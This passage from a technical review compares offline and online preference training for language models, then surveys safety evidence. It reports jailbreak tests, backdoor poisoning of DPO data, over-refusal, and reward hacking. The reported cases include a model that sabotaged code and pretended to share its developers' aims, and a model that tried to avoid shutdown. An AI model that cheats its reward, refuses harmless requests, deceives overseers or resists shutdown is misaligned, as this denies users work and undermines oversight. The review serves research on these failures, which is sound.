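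The offline run is a fairer baseline than most. It trained on the starting model's own answers, labelled by the same scorer as in the other runs, so neither text from other models nor the lack of a reward model can explain why it did worse. On chat, all the DPO runs used the same optimisation settings. The maths comparison is less well controlled because the offline run kept its reference model fixed while the others updated theirs along with the sampling model.

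Updating the reference mattered because, with a fixed one, online DPO on maths problems could collapse into very short answers, and its validation reward fell. Short answers were more often correct early in training, and the unstable run came to favour them. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw DPO runs diverge suddenly and often. Increasing epsilon, the small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this rarer. An offline loss therefore doesn't guarantee a stable run once the data start to change.

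Entropy fell sharply in every maths run with refreshed answers, and adding an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this happens because the training data become less varied as the policy's answers do. Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the maths runs. The preferred answers did not lose much probability, and adding an imitation term did not help.

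Refreshing the sampling model less often also makes better use of hardware. If it is refreshed every 100 updates, it can generate responses to the prompts for the next 100 updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights.

### How much of the gain comes from the preference model

An iterative run adds new answers to offline DPO, along with a separate model to label them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate the effects of these two additions. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to relabel single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's data, with 4,700 training prompts, and to judge the results. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For iterative DPO, they trained an explicit preference model of the same size on the relabelled pairs and used it to label eight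 new answers per prompt over three rounds.

They then replaced the explicit model's labels with the DPO policy's implicit rewards. Each win rate below is the average of a policy's results against the supervised model and against the dataset's preferred answers.

| Training | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterative DPO, implicit labels | 66.8% | – |
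| Iterative DPO, explicit labels | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| DP3O (offline) | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | 74.3% | – |

New rounds with implicit labels gained 3.5 points, and using the explicit model as the labeller added another 5.9. On these figures, the choice of labeller accounts for about 63% of the 9.4-point gap. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

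One possible reason is that the explicit model is less prone to fitting wrong labels. When the team assigned the training labels at random in a separate test, DPO memorised them and its training loss fell close to zero, while the explicit model stayed near chance. The two models differed only in how they turned the network's output into a preference. The explicit model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one score, whereas the DPO policy's has about 103 million and contributes to the reward at every token. Explicit models can still overfit, as the InstructGPT team found when it shuffled overlapping pairs.

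DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation) brings the explicit model into offline training. The developer first fits the preference model, then has it estimate the probability p̂ that the labelled winner is really better. The policy trains on the original pairs with a soft target:

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[q \log p_\pi + (1-q)\log(1-p_\pi)\big]$$

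Here p_π is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the labelled winner. With α at 1, this is ordinary DPO. If the preference model gives summary B a 70% chance of beating A and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 1.7. Above that, it reduces the margin, whereas the DPO loss would keep increasing it.

DP3O needed 42% less training time than iterative DPO. In the paper's table, it closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, although the paper calls DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O beat offline DPO by 1.1 points with Llama-3-8B and 2.5 points with Mistral-7B.

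The results of Lanchantin and colleagues also limit how much of the improvement can be attributed to the labeller. Their offline run scored 30 points below online DPO on AlpacaEval, even though it had an explicit scorer from the start. A good scorer and fresh answers both seem to help, and DP3O supplies only the scorer.

### Which parts of RLHF come back

Adding fresh outputs brings back work that offline training avoids, most obviously sampling. DPO trains on two answers per prompt, but the policy may have to generate 16 to find those two. The developer also needs a scorer, which brings its own biases. Dong and colleagues' reward model slightly favoured long answers, and their policy's answers became much longer than the supervised model's. One remedy they tested was to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token.

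When a reward model scores fresh samples in repeated rounds, over-optimisation can return in its original form, because the policy can find new errors in the reward model between rounds. Dong and colleagues could reach 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but results on academic tests then dropped significantly. They released the model that scored 31.3%, after people had read its answers to randomly chosen prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on chat alone cut accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3% and kept the gains on chat.

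Adding fresh outputs is riskier when the labels are unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, the preference model had little left to learn, and iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19.3% in the first round to 12.8% and then 11.3%. Offline DPO reached 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%. The offline policies could learn only the errors already in the data, while the iterative policy kept producing new answers that the poorly trained preference model could mislabel. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO by five points, but DP3O beat both.

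Training DPO on fresh outputs still requires no critic, token-level advantages or clipped probability ratios. DPO compares complete answers, so it does not need to estimate each token's contribution. Its loss also does not use the probability that the inference engine assigned to an answer when sampling it. A mismatch between the inference and training engines can therefore still affect which answers the policy writes, but it cannot produce the extreme importance weights that destabilise some online runs. The saving is smaller compared with GRPO, which also has no critic, and comes mainly from training on two answers instead of the whole group.

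### What developers have published

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large-scale example of training in rounds at Meta. In each of six rounds, people compared answers from two different models and could edit the better one, which sometimes produced a ranking of three answers. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better. Dong and colleagues nevertheless list PPO among the methods behind the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the published accounts do not fully agree.

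*Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes offline DPO followed by two rounds with 16 new answers per prompt. The developers saved GPU memory by storing the reference model's log-probabilities before each round. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes fully online DPO, in which the current policy writes two answers per prompt and a reward model ranks them. Its developers report that this matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO and was particularly important for fixing faults such as answers that never end. A fixed dataset is unlikely to contain that fault unless the model that wrote the answers had it too.

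Other developers use DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two open model families, were both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs match an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). This goes against the advice to use the policy's own answers, yet it worked. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the preferred answers made it worse on every test, while DPO improved it, so the benefit came from the contrast with the weaker answers.

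The Olmo team also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the supervised fine-tuned model and the DPO model. Starting from the DPO model gave better results overall, although starting from the supervised fine-tuned model did nearly as well on some hard maths tests. Faults can also carry over. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning.

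*Thomson* (2026) uses two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning, the second on synthetic preferences for research agents, because it considers this a much cheaper way to warm up the policy. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses a short DPO run after distillation from a larger model, then alternates reinforcement learning with brief supervised stages.

Some recipes have no DPO stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO applied directly after supervised fine-tuning. Answers to every prompt could be checked automatically, so Mellum2's developers saw no reason to add a reward model whose noise could dominate training. According to *What Broke & Why*, DeepSeek-R1 used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The best answers from the first stage became the examples for a new round of supervised fine-tuning.

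Most of these reports explain a choice without publishing a controlled test of the alternatives. Closed laboratories publish even less, so outsiders cannot tell how much offline preference training the leading commercial models receive. Even OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does not include the full training recipe.

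## Evidence on safety

Most studies of safety training measure how often the finished model gives a harmful answer. Fewer test how attacks or bad labels affect it, and hardly any record what a model does during training.

### Harmful requests

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of answers. Experts labelled each pair separately for helpfulness and safety, and each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe. The team merged these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

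The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows how often each trained model gave a safe answer, and its helpfulness score relative to Beaver, the model released with the official SafeRLHF code.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
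| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| + dropping pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| + dropping pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Plain DPO raised the model's safety rate by only 14 points. One likely reason is that the Alpaca model rarely wrote answers like those in the dataset. Fine-tuning it first on SafeRLHF's own safe answers added another 16 points, which supports this explanation. PPO started from the same Alpaca model and didn't need the extra fine-tuning, which hardly changed its safety rate but raised its helpfulness to +4.47.

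DPO reached a safety rate of 95.8% only with the extra fine-tuning and both filters. The second filter removed every pair that taught the model to be helpful, and the helpfulness score fell by more than five points. The filters lowered PPO's safety rate to 92.6% with the first and 94.9% with both. With both filters, PPO's helpfulness dropped to −8.04. Its reward model had learned only about safety, so the policy often declined to answer.

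Iterative DPO closed the safety gap, reaching a safety rate of 99.7% by the second round, but its models were less helpful than the Alpaca model they came from. A model that refuses everything would get a near-perfect safety rate, so the rate means little without a measure of helpfulness. Only PPO did very well on both safety and helpfulness. The pattern was similar with Llama 1, where PPO gave safe answers 98.6% of the time, DPO 93.1% and iterative DPO 100%. Of these, only PPO was more helpful than Beaver.

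### How far to trust the safety rates

These scores come from a single pair of evaluation models, the official SafeRLHF reward and cost models. The team didn't use either model in training, but PPO's own reward model was trained on the same kind of labels. If it shares errors with the evaluation models, PPO could exploit those errors without lowering its scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found this weakness in evaluation models trained on the same preferences as the reward model. Shared errors probably don't explain a 44-point gap between PPO and plain DPO, but they could explain much smaller ones.

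Different judges can also give very different safety rates for the same model. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two safety classifiers to assess a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO. One classified 57% of its answers as harmful and the other 19%. Safety rates from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers used the same judge.

The training labels are also unreliable guides to whether an answer is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the same family. The model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, because "preferred" in that dataset means only the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe.

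Training on a pair of unsafe answers can make one of them more likely, which may be why dropping such pairs helped DPO. This is also consistent with the refusal-rate experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which models refused less often after training on pairs that didn't clearly contrast refusing with complying.

### Training under a safety constraint

A merged preference label fixes the trade-off between helpfulness and safety before training begins. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, keeps them apart. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, where a positive cost means an unsafe answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, write its objective as

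$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0$$

PPO can't apply a hard limit on harm directly, so Safe RLHF turns the limit into a penalty. It maximises r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost (a measure of harm) and λ is the weight on the cost. During training, Safe RLHF raises λ when the policy's answers are too harmful and lowers it when they are within the limit.

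Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a polite refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5, the dangerous answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.0. At λ = 1, the refusal scores higher, also by 1.5 to 1.0. The scores are equal at λ = 0.75, and the developer doesn't have to find that value in advance. But the developer does have to train another model and keep another quantity stable. A frozen cost model of 7 billion parameters adds at least 14 GB to the memory PPO needs.

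SafeDPO is an offline counterpart, derived by subtracting a fixed penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. The optimal policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, except that each unsafe answer's probability is multiplied by exp(−C/β) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With C at 1 and β at 0.1, an unsafe answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to a safe one that had the same reward before the penalty. Under mild assumptions, the solution approaches that of Safe RLHF's constrained problem as C grows without limit.

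A very large C makes training numerically unstable, so SafeDPO gets most of the effect by editing the data. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then trains with a modified DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta\,(s_l - s_w)\big)\Big]$$

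Here r̂ is the implicit reward, s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and Δ is an extra margin that applies only when a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one. The worked pair in the DPO derivation had a margin of 0.6 and a weight of 0.35. If the rejected answer is unsafe and Δ is 1, the weight rises to 0.60, so the loss pushes the two answers apart for longer.

Xu and colleagues applied SafeDPO's data rule in one of their DPO runs, though they didn't test SafeDPO itself. They marked the safe answer as preferred when only one was safe, marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and dropped pairs in which both were unsafe. The resulting model had a safety rate of 80.8% and was the most helpful of their DPO models. The rule alone therefore improved both safety and helpfulness, but the model remained well behind PPO.

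Safe RLHF's cost model scores the answers the policy generates during training. SafeDPO's labels cover only the answers in its dataset, so its loss can fall even as the policy becomes more likely to give unsafe answers outside the dataset. Other methods fall between these two. Nguyen and colleagues list CDPO and CAN, which avoid PPO but still use reward and cost models to prepare the data, and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages.

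### Refusing too much

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models from different families on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and general instructions. DPO and SafeDPO reduced harmful answers the most, but they also made the models refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers. IPO caused little over-refusal but made the models only slightly safer.

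Their own loss, Suan, is a response to this trade-off:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term pushes hardest on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. In the worked pair, the policy already favours the preferred answer by 4 in log-probability. With τ at 1, the push is 0.007, compared with 0.035 for DPO at β = 0.1. The second term pulls both answers back towards their probabilities under the reference model. Both had become less likely in that example, so this term makes both more likely again. Raising the probability of the rejected answer is a drawback of keeping the model close to its starting point.

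Suan did almost as well as DPO on harmful requests, refused harmless requests less often and gave better answers. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings through their own tests but ran the other methods with published defaults. A harm rate can also be misleading on its own. In their tests with Llama 3.1, DPO at β = 0.01 damaged the model's writing so badly that the rate no longer measured safety.

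Kumar and colleagues found almost no over-refusal after DPO on one of the same two tests. They filtered their data to keep only pairs that contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole network, and started with chat models instead of base models. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so over-refusal doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of DPO.

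### Unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's refusals. Kumar and colleagues tested DPO against five kinds of jailbreak, using three models whose original safety training other developers had removed. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful, averaged over three training runs, for ordinary harmful requests from AdvBench and for an attack that forces the model to begin its answer as if it had agreed to help.

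| Model | AdvBench, DPO | AdvBench, Staged-Competence | Forced opening, DPO | Forced opening, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 7.8% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 9.7% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.1% | 0.3% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

After DPO, Yi-1.5-9B almost never answered a plain AdvBench request, but the attack still worked about a third of the time. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a model resists attacks. The AdvBench results also varied widely between models, and for Qwen3-8B the standard deviation between training runs was ten points.

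Staged-Competence, the team's own method, changes the order of the training data. The untrained model answers every prompt, and a pair counts as easy if the model's answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer in the pair than to the unsafe one. Training then runs in three stages from easy to hard. Within each stage, the pool of available pairs grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so that about 70% are available halfway through if the pool starts small. After each stage, the latest policy becomes the new reference model.

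Across three sets of unfamiliar requests, the method cut harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9%. The average success rate of the five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Resetting the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point, which could explain some of the gain. But a version with the growing pool and no resets achieved 9.7 points of the 13.6-point reduction on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that most of the gain came from the ordering.

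The improvement also extended beyond the first few words of an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, DPO lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers by 3.3 on average, and Staged-Competence lowered it by 9.0. This matters because a model that only learns to open with a refusal has little protection once an attacker controls the opening.

The DPO models were also less safe on kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. These kinds each made up less than 5% of the training prompts but together accounted for 39% of the test prompts. On these, the DPO models gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% on the better-covered kinds. Staged-Competence reduced the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%.

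None of these experiments included an online method. PPO or GRPO might generalise better because the policy trains on its own answers, or worse because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar requests. One of the attacks also reused inputs prepared on a different model, which is usually a weaker test than adapting the attack to the model being tested.

### Flipped and poisoned labels

Liu and colleagues swapped the labels on a random share of PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs and trained the Pythia model on the resulting data. Before any training, 73.3% of the model's answers were harmful according to the stricter of their two judges.

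| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 60.8% | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 66.3% | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

DPO lost most of its small benefit when 30% of the labels were flipped. Dr.DPO, an earlier method that optimises a cautious version of the loss to limit the effect of outliers, and the team's CompassDPO both did far better with 30% of the labels flipped than DPO did with none flipped. The choice of loss mattered more here than the added noise. The original labels may already contain many doubtful pairs, which would help explain why methods built for noise did so well without added noise.

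After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO uses the policy's own margins to find suspicious pairs, where the policy strongly favours the answer marked as rejected. If such a pair has a margin of −2, its DPO loss is 2.13, and with the labels swapped it would be 0.13. Mixing the two losses equally cuts the strength of the update from 0.88 to 0.38. CompassDPO limits this mixing in each batch, then softly caps the largest losses so that a few pairs can't dominate an update.

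This approach depends on the policy having learned the right preferences from the rest of the data. It is well suited to random flips because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of request. An attacker who corrupts the labels for one topic or phrase could make the wrong preference look consistent, and the approach might never detect those pairs. Liu and colleagues didn't test such targeted poisoning.

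*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) examines backdoors, where bad training data teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. DPO models learned harmful behaviour when as little as 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The paper gives a figure of 4% or more for PPO-based methods. In a dataset of 27,000 preference pairs, that means about 135 poisoned pairs for DPO and at least 1,080 for PPO.

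The comparison isn't quite even, because the lower figure relied on choosing the pairs with the most influence on DPO. Still, PPO plausibly has an advantage, because DPO trains the policy directly on a poisoned pair. In PPO, the pair affects the policy only through the reward model, and only if the policy generates answers that the reward model has learned to overrate.

Online training isn't safer against every kind of bad label. With 45% of labels flipped at random, the iterative DPO runs of Zhang, Zhou and Cai ended with much worse results than offline DPO. Offline training also lets the developer search the whole dataset for poisoned pairs before the first update, although a few well-disguised ones would be easy to miss.

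### Exploiting the reward

The disadvantage of online training is clearest when the reward is flawed. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared online, offline and mixed safety training on Qwen2.5 base models. The offline methods learned from pairs showing when to comply and when to refuse. The online methods used a reward model trained on general preference data from Anthropic and OpenAI.

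The team's own methods treat training as separating good answers from bad ones, using a chosen f-divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are, such as the KL divergence). The offline version separates preferred answers from rejected ones, while the online version, f-GRPO, separates the policy's above-average answers from its below-average ones. The hybrid adds the two losses with equal weight.

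The table compares Pearson χ², one of the six measures tested, with DPO and GRPO. Lower is better in the first two columns. The total score combines several robustness tests with three tests of general ability.

| Training | Attack success, AdvBench (7B) | Harmful answers, SALAD (7B) | General ability (7B) | Total score (7B) | Total score (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2% | 78.9% | 47.9 | 42.7 | 30.3 |
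| χ², offline | 0.0% | 16.2% | 48.2 | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| χ², hybrid | 0.0% | 14.7% | 47.9 | 62.3 | 46.1 |
| χ², online (f-GRPO) | 1.5% | 17.0% | 43.5 | 54.6 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 62.2% | 66.5% | 44.3 | 38.2 | 16.8 |

The online methods usually ranked last, and they lost more general ability. But the gap between GRPO and DPO was small with the larger model, and GRPO did better on SALAD's harmful requests. Five of the six online f-GRPO variants either beat DPO's total or came within three points of it. With χ², models trained online resisted attacks almost as well as those trained offline. The type of loss mattered at least as much as where the answers came from.

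Haldar and colleagues blame reward hacking. As an example, they show the smaller GRPO model refusing to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Refusing every request would explain that model's poor general ability, but it is hard to reconcile with the model's robustness score, which was the lowest of any they trained. Either the example is unusual or something else also went wrong.

The comparison also gave the offline methods examples of the exact behaviour the team wanted, while the online methods had to rely on a reward model trained for something broader. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, PPO's reward model learned from the safety data itself, and PPO did very well. Together, the two studies suggest that the success of online safety training is limited by how well the reward model matches the task.

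The hybrid is a sensible hedge because the stored pairs still influence the policy even where the reward model is wrong. It beat the purely offline version on four of the six measures with the larger model, but lost on four with the smaller one.

The theory behind f-GRPO guarantees that the average reward rises and, for suitable choices of loss, eventually reaches its maximum. This is useful when a program can check the answers, but maximising a learned reward could lead directly to over-optimisation. The guarantee for the hybrid assumes that better answers never get lower rewards, an assumption that fails when a reward model has exploitable errors.

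### When reward hacking spreads

A model that exploits its reward may also behave badly in ways that nobody rewarded. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given descriptions of ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained online on real tasks where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage code and pretend to share its developers' aims. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat but left much of the misbehaviour on agent tasks.

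The flattery in the GPT-4o update also came from a flawed reward, but the coding result is more worrying because the new behaviour went well beyond what the reward encouraged. The coding result also means that a safety test limited to chat could miss the problem.

Training offline on the outputs of such a model wouldn't reliably avoid this. An offline learner can't discover a new cheat by trial and error, but it can learn one from its data. If a developer prefers a program because it passes its tests, and it passes them by cheating, DPO will make cheating more likely. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar, using supervised fine-tuning to train models on stored examples of cheating on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 then showed unrelated misbehaviour, such as trying to avoid being shut down. Preference training, which the paper didn't test, could have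 a weaker or stronger effect.

A developer can remove examples of cheating from the data before offline training. This is harder in online training, where new ones can emerge as the policy learns. Filtering catches only the cheats that someone can recognise, and removing those may not be enough, because the work on Olmo 3's sycophancy suggests that preference pairs can pass on a fault that none of them contains.

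### Conduct during training

An offline learner takes no actions while it trains. If it learns something dangerous from the data, the danger begins when somebody uses the model, so the developer has a chance to test it first.

Online preference training for chat is only slightly different from offline training. The policy writes new answers, but they go to a reward model and nobody has to act on them. When Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a model to write offensive text overnight, the text reached no one beyond the labellers.

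Once a policy has tools, its answers can include actions that take effect before any reward arrives. OffSeeker's developers estimated $350 in search fees for a training run that, at their quoted rate, would have sent about 350,000 queries to outside services. An agent that can run code could do more damage than one that can only search. The KL penalty and PPO's clipping slow large changes in behaviour, but neither can block a particular action. The developer has to do that by restricting what the agent can reach and watching what it does.

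The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool-using work with its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause applied to agents with tools, not to preference training for chat.

Safety here depends on whether the model uses tools, not on the choice between PPO and DPO. OffSeeker was trained offline, but its data came from agents that had already searched the web. With iterative DPO, such an agent would act under each new policy between rounds of training. A developer can at least inspect one round's actions before starting the next, whereas a fully online agent may act thousands of times between inspections.

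None of the safety comparisons from SafeRLHF to f-GRPO recorded how models behaved during training, and for chat models there was little to record. The argument that offline training is safer during training therefore rests on how the two procedures work, not on a measured difference in how often they cause harm.
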